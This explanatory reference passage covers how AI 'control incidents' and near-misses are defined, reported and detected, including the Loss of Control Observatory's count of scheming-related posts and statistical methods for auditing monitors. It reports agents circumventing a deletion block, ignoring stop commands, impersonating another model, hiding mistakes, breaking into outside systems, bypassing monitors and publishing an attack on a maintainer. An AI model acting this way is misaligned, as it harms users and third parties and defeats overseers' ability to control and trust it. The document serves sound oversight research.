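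*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* calls such an event a "control incident", which it defines as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published this guidance on 16 October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

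A control incident need not harm anyone or affect anyone outside the company, and it can occur during training, evaluation or use. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify as a control incident.

The guidance excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Its practices are also voluntary for developers.

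The government has meanwhile been working on a reporting process. President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Within days, it declared that developers had a duty to report incidents, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the account it relayed specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Hoefer, it also put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

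Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said two days later that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027, 120 days after it was created.

The process was still unfinished on 12 November, when Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December, officials and AI companies agreed on dates for hiring external auditors and for reviews by board committees. The summary in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no reporting process. As of early December 2026, the federal government has voluntary guidance and has demanded reports, but it has not announced any procedure to make near-miss reporting compulsory.

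### What developers disclose voluntarily

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or unauthorised ways. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes the first six reports, which include cases of models hiding mistakes from users and of models uploading files to the internet to cite them. Such cases might never appear in the news, so the reports add information that public databases lack.

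OpenAI warned that the six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs and do not cover every known case. The company also decides which cases qualify. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that the company knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The second reason is a problem for anyone estimating how often such events occur, because a rate has to include repeated events.

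Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that the company did not detect it for 72 days. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it would not have revealed the tip any sooner.

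An executive at the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and puts the likely total above 80. The higher figure is the executive's own tally, and Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, CNA's report of the November meeting confirms that companies often disclosed such events weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

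### Should the duties be wider?

The research organisation GovAI published seven proposals in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that policymakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near-misses
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses
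- require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of early and candid reports
- require developers to plan and carry out fixes, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons

The first two would affect the data most, because many events that now have no chance of being recorded would have one. The third and seventh address a gap in EU law. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

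Voluntary and citizen reports can supplement mandatory ones. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, builds on its earlier proposal for a hybrid system that would combine all three. Companies would have to report serious cases, while other people could report events that no one is required to report. California has a small part of such a system. The California Legislature's bill text also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the same high threshold applies to their reports.

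One objection to wider reporting duties is their cost to developers. Arnold and Llerena reply that a broad duty can be inexpensive if each report is brief. A company could send a short notice during an emergency and the details later, and cover less urgent events in periodic reports. This would limit the cost of writing reports but not the cost of finding near-misses among millions of logged actions, which could be much larger.

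A regulator might also receive more reports than it can read. ASRS handles about 408 per working day by recording a broad category for every report and analysing only some of them in depth. But a person has already judged each of those events worth reporting, whereas automated monitors could generate any number of reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies combine reports. For statistical purposes, a combined report could be better than separate ones if it included exposure. "Twelve blocked escapes in 3 million agent sessions" gives a rate of 4 per million, which couldn't be calculated from twelve separate reports alone.

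Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and GovAI both propose legal safe harbours for this reason. The aviation waiver is a narrow precedent because it protects individuals who made honest mistakes and excludes accidents and crimes. Under AI laws, companies mostly report on themselves, and a waiver for a company could also shield a decision to release an unsafe product.

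It is unclear whether US developers will get such protection. In November, the federal task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, presents this as an incentive for AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. CNA's account is closer to Geller's, since it refers to banks, energy suppliers and other providers of critical infrastructure.

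Reports may also contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. California exempts them from its public records law. Arnold and Llerena support confidentiality but warn that some state laws also stop agencies from sharing what they learn about internal use with the federal government, which is better placed to act on it. Removing names, as NASA does, would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier developers that the details of a major breach could identify the company.

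### Reports from health care

Mandatory reporting can cover events that caused no harm, as it does for medical devices in the US. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and also malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports go into MAUDE, a public database run by the Food and Drug Administration.

In *More than Algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm, 66% described a hazard that could have led to harm, and 4% described a near-miss in which someone intervened in time. A reporting duty limited to actual harm would have excluded most of them.

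Faults in the devices accounted for 93% of the events and mistakes in using them for 7%, but those mistakes were about four times as likely to cause harm. The 7% share may partly reflect who reports, since a manufacturer can find a fault in its own product more easily than it can learn that a doctor misread a correct result. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people used each device, so its reports can't show the rate of harm per use.

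A newer channel more closely resembles the aviation system. In August 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors and near-misses involving AI. Health workers can report confidentially and for free. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a risk. Unlike the FAA, however, ECRI is a nonprofit and so cannot waive penalties. ECRI's announcement gives no results from the channel, so it is too early to judge how many near-misses it will find.

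ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

These figures do not give a national rate. ECRI does not describe the 124 respondents as a random sample, and even if they were one, the 95% confidence interval for the 9% would be roughly 5% to 15%. The percentages also count respondents, not errors or patients, so a manager who saw one error counts the same as a manager who saw fifty. About 43 respondents (35%), people whose work mostly concerns safety and quality, could not say whether they had seen an AI error. This suggests a limit on any reporting system in health care, because a confidential form would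 not have helped them recognise one.

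## Can incidents be found in what users post online?

A programmer whose coding agent deletes a file may never file a report, but may well post a screenshot of the agent's apology. The Loss of Control Observatory looks for such posts on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and reports 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. The method clearly finds failures that news databases miss, but it is much less clear how many of the 698 incidents are genuine or why the number rose.

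### What the observatory counts

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system hides what it is doing while it works towards something its user or developer did not intend. The much broader term "scheming-related" covers any behaviour that is similar to scheming, may be a precursor to it or could help researchers understand it, even if only half of the definition applies. It therefore includes openly ignoring an instruction and pretending to have done the work.

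In one case, an agent was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them. Another agent kept deleting and archiving hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. A third failed to start Claude Opus, a different model its user had asked for, and then posed as Claude Opus for seven hours.

This study uses "incident" more broadly than the rest of this reference, to include cases that caused no harm, such as near-misses. The scoring model rated harm separately, but the study does not publish how many of the 698 cases caused any. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most harms as minor or easy to reverse. The exceptions include an agent that destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of student submissions, and another that erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs.

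They also concede that a misunderstood instruction could explain the most damaging cases at least as well as scheming could. So it is safer to read the series as a count of AI systems acting against someone's wishes than as a count of scheming.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

| Stage | What remained | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | |
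| Screening by a cheap model | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Scoring by a stronger model | 895 posts | 0.49% |
| Removal of duplicates | 698 incidents | 78% |

The search collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat as evidence. The misbehaviour list alone had over 1,000 keywords, built from terms such as "delete" and "without permission", and the words of alarm included "wtf". The study treats shared chat links as impossible to fake. Screenshots can be doctored, but they can show agents working outside a chat window.

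A fast, inexpensive language model then screened the posts. Its instructions favoured recall, telling it to rate a post higher when in doubt.

The next stage reversed the priority. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from Anthropic, read each remaining post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9. It was instructed to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain, treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and penalise jokes, advertising, complaints about political bias and behaviour that users had deliberately provoked. Posts without a transcript were supposed to score 0, but at least one got through. Posts that scored 5 or more counted as credible, unless they described an experiment.

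Suppose the programmer with the deleted file posts a screenshot and adds "wtf". The search would find the post, and the screening model would probably keep it. The post should then score below 5 if the agent had misread a vague request to tidy up, but it could score 5 or more if the programmer had told the agent not to delete anything. The observatory therefore leaves out many ordinary accidents on purpose.

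The last stage removed duplicates in three steps:

1. A program compared the wording of the summaries and grouped similar ones, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups.
2. It merged groups that named the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, provided that their wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690.
3. A review of every group with three or more posts corrected some of the merges, which brought the total to 698. The study calls this review manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it, so it is unclear how much of it people did.

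Without this stage, viral stories would have inflated the count. The deleted emails case alone accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. But the second step also wrongly merged six unrelated deletions by Claude, including those of a database, a set of user accounts and a Downloads folder, because all six matched "Claude" and "deleted data". The review separated them.

The review may have split posts about Replit, a coding tool, into too many incidents. It counted one group of five posts as five incidents, but according to the study, two of those posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same erased codebase, and one is a round-up of failures by several agents. The database may also have been deleted before the study began, since Fortune reported a very similar Replit case in July 2025. The series uses the dates of posts, which can be months later than the events. A few such errors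 would hardly change a total of 698, but the review didn't cover groups of one or two posts, which make up nearly all of the list.

### How much depends on the cut at 5

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest passing score. A post scores 5 when it clearly shows something that looks misaligned or covert and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. With a minimum score of 6, the study would have reported 182 incidents, and with a minimum of 7, it would have reported 30.

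No incident scored 9. In the only one that scored 8, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which included no direction to do anything like this. This case is much better documented than most because both the maintainer and the owner gave public accounts.

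### Does the scoring model agree with people?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. They chose some that showed the behaviours of interest and others that the search had returned but that showed nothing relevant. Two experts scored every post, and the average of their scores became the reference. If their scores differed by more than two points, they discussed the post before the scores were averaged. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each.

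The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same post. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference when each score from one rater is paired with every score from the other, regardless of which posts they belong to. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the differences are squared, one disagreement of four points weighs as much as sixteen disagreements of one point.

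Here is an invented example with four posts:

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The observed disagreement is 10/4 = 2.5. Across all 16 possible pairings of scores, the average squared difference is 8.5, so $\kappa = 1 - 2.5/8.5 \approx 0.71$.

The two experts had an agreement score of 0.70, which a common guideline calls "substantial". Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus, the highest of the nine models, so the authors chose it. It was also very consistent when it scored the same post again.

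Kappa does not show how often raters agree about what counts as an incident. In the example, rater A would pass posts 3 and 4, while rater B would pass only post 4. Their kappa is 0.71, but for a quarter of the posts they disagree about whether the post passes, which is the only question that affects the count. In the real data, most of the incidents are right at the cutoff.

Nor does 0.77 against 0.70 show that the model judges better than a person. The model's score was compared with an average of two people, and averaging cancels some of their individual errors. If 70% of the variation in each expert's scores reflects a shared judgement and 30% is independent error, averaging halves the error to 15%. A third, equally good expert would then be expected to reach

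$$\kappa \approx \frac{2 \times 0.70}{1 + 0.85} \approx 0.76$$

against that average. So the model did about as well as another expert might have done. Even that is probably a little generous, because the best of nine models on a particular set of 52 posts is likely to owe part of its lead to luck.

### Why 52 posts cannot give precision or recall

Only about one collected post in 5,000 led to a separate incident. A random sample of 52 would almost certainly have contained none, so the posts had to be selected by hand. But hand-picked examples may be easier to judge than typical ones. With a base rate this low, even a tiny false-positive rate can make most flagged posts false positives.

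Suppose all 52 test posts had been harmless and the model had correctly scored every one below 5. We could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its false-positive rate is under 5.6%. The model passed 895 of 183,420 posts, so a false-positive rate of 0.49%, well within that limit, would be enough to make all 895 false alarms. It is implausible that all of them were, given the strict instructions and the detail in the published examples, but the test cannot show whether the model's precision is 90% or 50%.

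Experts who did not know the scores could estimate the precision to within about seven percentage points by reading a random 200 of the 895 posts, which would take fairly little work. Measuring recall would take far more. The screening model discarded 3.2 million posts, and the study reports no test of how many of these it should have kept. If one in 10,000 of them described a real incident, screening lost about 320 reports.

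MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar comparison on easier material, in which eight language models and two expert reviewers classified reports from the AI Incident Database in a pilot. Editors had already accepted those reports as incidents, so the models only had to sort them. A good result there would not show that a model can find the rare genuine incident among thousands of irrelevant posts.

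### Did incidents really rise fivefold?

The study compares its first 32 days, from 12 October to 12 November 2025, with its last 32, from 9 February to 12 March 2026.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Chance is an implausible explanation for a rise from 2 to 10 incidents a day. More talk about AI on X cannot explain all of the rise either, because incidents grew much faster than both kinds of post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and found growth of about 47% a month. When they adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post, the growth rate fell to roughly 27% a month (calculated from their published coefficient).

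A constant rate of false alarms doesn't explain the rise either. If all 65 incidents in the first period had been false alarms, the same rate per screened post would have produced about 111 in the last period, but the study found 319. False alarms could explain the rest only if the posts had become more misleading.

The most obvious remaining explanation is that people used more agents. Neither comparison measures this, since the negative posts cover any complaint about AI, including complaints about chatbot answers that involve no agent. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and several models built for longer independent tasks followed during the study. If the number of agent sessions had grown 3.5-fold and the chance of a failure reaching the observatory's list had risen by 40%, listed incidents would have increased 4.9-fold ($3.5 \times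 1.4$) with no change in how often agents fail.

An incident's chance of reaching the list could easily have risen. A coding agent leaves a running text record of what it did, which is easy to screenshot and often damning. As users moved from chatbots to agents, more of their complaints may have included the evidence needed for a score of 5. This would raise the number of incidents per screened post, which nearly tripled over the period, even if the agents behaved no worse.

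Posting habits on X may also have changed. The matplotlib story spread in mid-February, during the final period, and may have encouraged other users to post cases they would otherwise not have shared. Removing duplicates doesn't correct for this, because the additional posts describe separate cases.

Faked screenshots are a weaker explanation for the trend. They could inflate every month's total, but they would explain the rise only if they had increased faster than other posts. That could have happened if fakes began to attract more attention, but the study has no evidence either way.

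The authors say that their method cannot reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheme, and they list greater use of agents and changed reporting among the possible causes of the increase they found. Their abstract is less careful. It describes a 4.9-fold increase in "real-world incidents", but that figure is the increase in the number of incidents they found on X.

### The figures for summer 2026

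CLTR released new figures on 28 August 2026. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,600. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), an automatically generated summary, gives 1,664 up to 9 August, but it is unclear whether that total includes cases from 2025. The summary also gives a record average of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August.

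Recorded incidents nearly doubled from June to July, which made headlines, but June was a low point. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that discusses a chart from the Guardian, describes a peak in March and a decline over the next few months before the July surge. July's 306 incidents average 9.9 a day, compared with 10.0 a day in the last 32 days of the original study. If the observatory counted the same way throughout, the daily rate had only returned to its late-winter level, and the fivefold growth of the first five months had not continued. If people also used agents more in July than in March, which seems likely, recorded incidents per use had fallen.

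Eastern Eye describes one of the newer cases, at a gym in Australia. Without its user's knowledge, an OpenClaw agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class to get the user a place. The agent later apologised but could not restore the other member's place. Researchers see the case as an example of an AI system pursuing an objective in a way that conflicts with its user's intentions.

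### What other records make of the same events, and what X leaves out

The OECD's news monitor also included the observatory's July figures, but its entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, counts the press story about more than 300 incidents as a single incident. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries covering every kind of AI harm from May through July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone. The two totals use different definitions, so their ratio does not show what share the database missed. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database held only a small fraction of their cases.

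Posts on X also miss some kinds of incidents. Software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, as Eastern Eye notes, so failures in hospitals, schools and public offices are probably underrepresented in the data. Many professionals cannot share a transcript because their work is confidential, and less technical users may not realise that anything unusual has happened.

The gap is worst for the behaviour the study is named after. Users can post only the deceptions they discover, and many of the published examples end with the AI system admitting what it did when confronted. A fall in the count could therefore mean that agents deceive people less often or that they hide it better.

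Failures inside AI companies rarely reach X. In September 2026, Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. The evidence for these cases is in the companies' own logs. Most of the cases came from internal testing and are not known to have caused tangible harm, so they cannot be compared directly with the observatory's counts.

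## How do developers find rare failures in their own logs?

A coding agent's log usually contains each delete command and the surrounding conversation, but it rarely shows whether the user wanted the file deleted. A developer with a million such conversations has almost no labels showing which ones are failures, so they have to search for the failures and then estimate how many they missed. Several failures that AI companies disclosed in 2026 had been in stored transcripts for months.

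### Rules and classifiers

The simplest search uses a rule. For example, a developer could pull every conversation in which the agent ran a delete command and the user wrote "undo" or "restore" within the next few messages. Rules take little compute, but they find only failures that leave a trace somebody anticipated. This one would miss a user who complained in Portuguese or recovered the file from a backup without saying anything.

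A classifier estimates how likely a conversation is to contain a failure. Engineers train it on human-labelled examples or give a general language model a written description of what to look for. The classifier can recognise wording that no rule lists, but it relies on new failures resembling the examples or the description, and on the text containing the evidence.

Large searches combine a filter with review by a model. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. The filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the filter flagged. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

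Finding all four is only weak evidence of high recall. A search that finds each case with probability $r$ finds all four with probability $r^4$, so a search that misses half the cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The check also wasn't blind, because Anthropic knew which cases the search should find. The first stage may have missed very little, since a model that reaches the internet will usually leave an address in its log. But two stages with 90% recall each would together find only 81% of cases.

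Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated that as true and so detected no real harm, which shows that a classifier relying on an agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistakes.

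Classifiers that read one conversation at a time also miss patterns spread across many conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment, describes attackers who used stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

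### Clusters and outliers

Unlike rules and classifiers, clustering doesn't need someone to describe the failure first. A program groups similar conversations, and a person looks through the groups for anything worrying. A well-known early example is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. A language model summarised each conversation, a program grouped summaries with similar embeddings, and a model described each group. Analysts read the descriptions instead of the conversations, and Clio hid groups that came from too few users. Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that produced text to manipulate search engines, although their individual conversations did not necessarily break the rules.

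Clustering works only if similar failures land in the same group and there are enough of them to form one. Neither condition is likely to hold for the deleted file. A clean-up that went wrong has nearly the same topic as one that went well, so both would land in a group called something like "organise project folders". And if analysts could see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations (an invented figure), a failure that occurred 100 times could not appear as its own group.

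The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) cites two limits that Clio's creators acknowledged. Increasing privacy reduces detail, and patterns in one company's traffic may not hold for another's.

Anthropic later used Clio mainly to describe ordinary use, for example in its Economic Index, a series on the kinds of work people bring to Claude. When Anthropic searched for serious failures in 2026, it scanned transcripts one by one. Clustering is still useful for understanding a failure after someone has found it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

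An anomaly detector scores each item by its distance from the usual. For a single measurement $x$, the score can be

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Suppose agents run an average of 4 delete commands per session, with a standard deviation of 3. A programmer who has an agent clear out 40 temporary files produces a score of 12, although nothing has gone wrong. The session in which an agent deletes the one file its user needed scores −1 and looks entirely ordinary.

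An anomaly detector flags unusual events, whether or not they are harmful. It catches harmful events only if they differ from normal ones in whatever it measures, so it helps to measure signs of harm, such as whether the user restored a file right after the agent deleted it. Common failures are especially hard to detect because they become part of the average. Banks and network operators have long used anomaly scores to catch fraud and intrusions, where criminals often behave unlike ordinary customers, but an agent that makes a mistake during routine work may not stand out.

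### Learning from a few known failures

A developer often has a few confirmed failures, perhaps from user complaints, and many conversations that nobody has checked. Training a classifier with the complaints labeled as failures and everything else labeled as safe trains it to label failures that nobody complained about as safe.

Methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data try to correct for this. In a standard version, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, $f(x)$ is the probability that a conversation with features $x$ contains a failure. The probability that it contains a failure which somebody also reported is $g(x)$. If every failure has the same chance $c$ of a report, then

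$$g(x) = c\,f(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(x) = \frac{g(x)}{c}$$

A classifier trained to separate reported failures from everything else estimates $g$. To estimate $c$, the developer runs the classifier on some confirmed failures held out of training. If the features make failures easy to recognise, $f(x)$ is close to 1 for these cases, so their average score estimates $c$. With 40 reported failures and an average score of 0.05, the estimated total would be 40/0.05 = 800 failures.

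The method's weak point is its assumption about $c$, which is the same as the recording probability. Suppose agents cause 60 large deletions and 10,000 small ones, and users report half of the large ones and one in a thousand of the small ones. The developer again has 40 reports, 30 of large deletions and 10 of small ones. Even with a perfect estimate of $g$, the average score of the reported cases would be about 0.375, because most of them are large. The method would then estimate 107 failures, when the true number is 10,060.

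The technique has worked in other fields, for example to find relevant records in protein databases. For AI failures, its safest use is probably to rank conversations for human review, since a ranking can help reviewers even when the estimated total is wrong.

### How many failures did the search miss?

Human reviewers can estimate how many flagged items are real failures by reading a random sample. Suppose a search of 1 million items flags 10,000. Reviewers read 500 of these, chosen at random, and find 45 real failures, or 9%, which implies about 900 among all the flagged items. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 680 to 1,180.

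They also need to sample the 990,000 items that the search did not flag. Say they read 2,000 and find no failures. If a share $q$ of the unflagged items contain a failure, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-q)^n$. The largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

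Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, and 0.15% of 990,000 is 1,485. So the search may have found anywhere from about 38% of the failures (900 out of 2,385) to all of them.

Lowering the bound to 100 missed failures would take a sample of 29,700 items with no failures. At two minutes per item, one person would need about 25 weeks to review it. Reviewers could instead concentrate on borderline items, which the classifier almost flagged. They would probably find more failures per hour but learn less about the total. If they read 1,000 of 40,000 borderline items and 1,000 of the other 950,000 and found no failures, the bound for the larger group alone would be 2,850.

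These methods depend on reviewers recognising a failure when they read one. A reviewer who sees only a delete command may judge it harmless, so each item in the sample should include what the user asked for and how they reacted.

A review at Anthropic shows how much depends on which items people read. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapons filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of their warnings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later had a model check the saved text of about 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

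- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62 transcripts in one group and a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The first group has no sampling error because staff read every transcript. For the red-teaming group, 30 clean transcripts give an upper bound of 10% on the rate of such misuse, or about 38 transcripts. This is weak assurance, because Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have obtained a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

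The account mentions no sample of unflagged exchanges, so the checking model's recall is unknown. A sample would have helped only a little, because even if staff had read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and found no failures, the upper bound on the number missed would still have been about 40,000.

### Correcting the flagged share

If a developer knows how often a classifier errs, a formula from epidemiology can correct the flagged share without a new audit. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Besides recall, it uses specificity, the share of harmless items that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. If the true prevalence is $\pi$, the flagged share combines real failures and false alarms:

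$$\text{flagged share} = \text{recall} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The table applies this to a classifier with 90% recall that flags 1.05% of a million items.

| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | Failures per million items |
|---|---|---|
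| 99.05% | 0.112% | 1,123 |
| 99.00% | 0.056% | 562 |
| 98.95% | 0% | 0 |

A change of 0.05 percentage points in specificity either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. To measure specificity that precisely, reviewers would have to label about 152,000 harmless items by hand. Specificity can also change when people start using the system for new purposes, so last year's measurement might be wrong this year. If specificity falls below 98.95% in this example, the formula gives a negative number of failures. The audit of flagged items avoids this problem because it measures precision on those same items.

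In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

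The formula shows why that caution matters even before anyone uses the figures to estimate a trend. If 0.07% of users truly showed signs of psychosis or mania, even a classifier with a specificity of 99.93% would wrongly flag about another 0.07%, making the uncorrected figure twice as high as it should be.

Some published rates for AI agents are lower still. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's offline monitoring of the Mythos Preview model found attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model) and clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002%, or 2 per million. One false alarm per 500,000 completions would be enough to produce the whole of the second rate, while a monitor with low recall could miss most of the real cases. Such rates are best read as how often monitors found misbehaviour and reviewers confirmed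 it, which may differ from how often it happened.

### How long failures stayed hidden in 2026

The agent failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that a logged event can go unnoticed for a long time.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Three Claude models break into outside systems | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Up to 4 months |
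| An early Claude Opus 4.6 does the same | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |
| A Claude model submits visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026 (disputed) | Late September 2026 | About 13 months |

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates OpenAI's discovery to 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the discovery came when OpenAI, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack by matching logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox with records from its own platform. Two separate records are much better than one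 because each can reveal events missing from the other.

Counted from the first warning signs, the delay was more than two months rather than 11 days. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the period 7–13 July. Their report is therefore not an independent check on what happened in May and June.

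In its report, OpenAI also argues that its product safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Developers remove protections in such tests to see what a model can do, which makes good monitoring more important.

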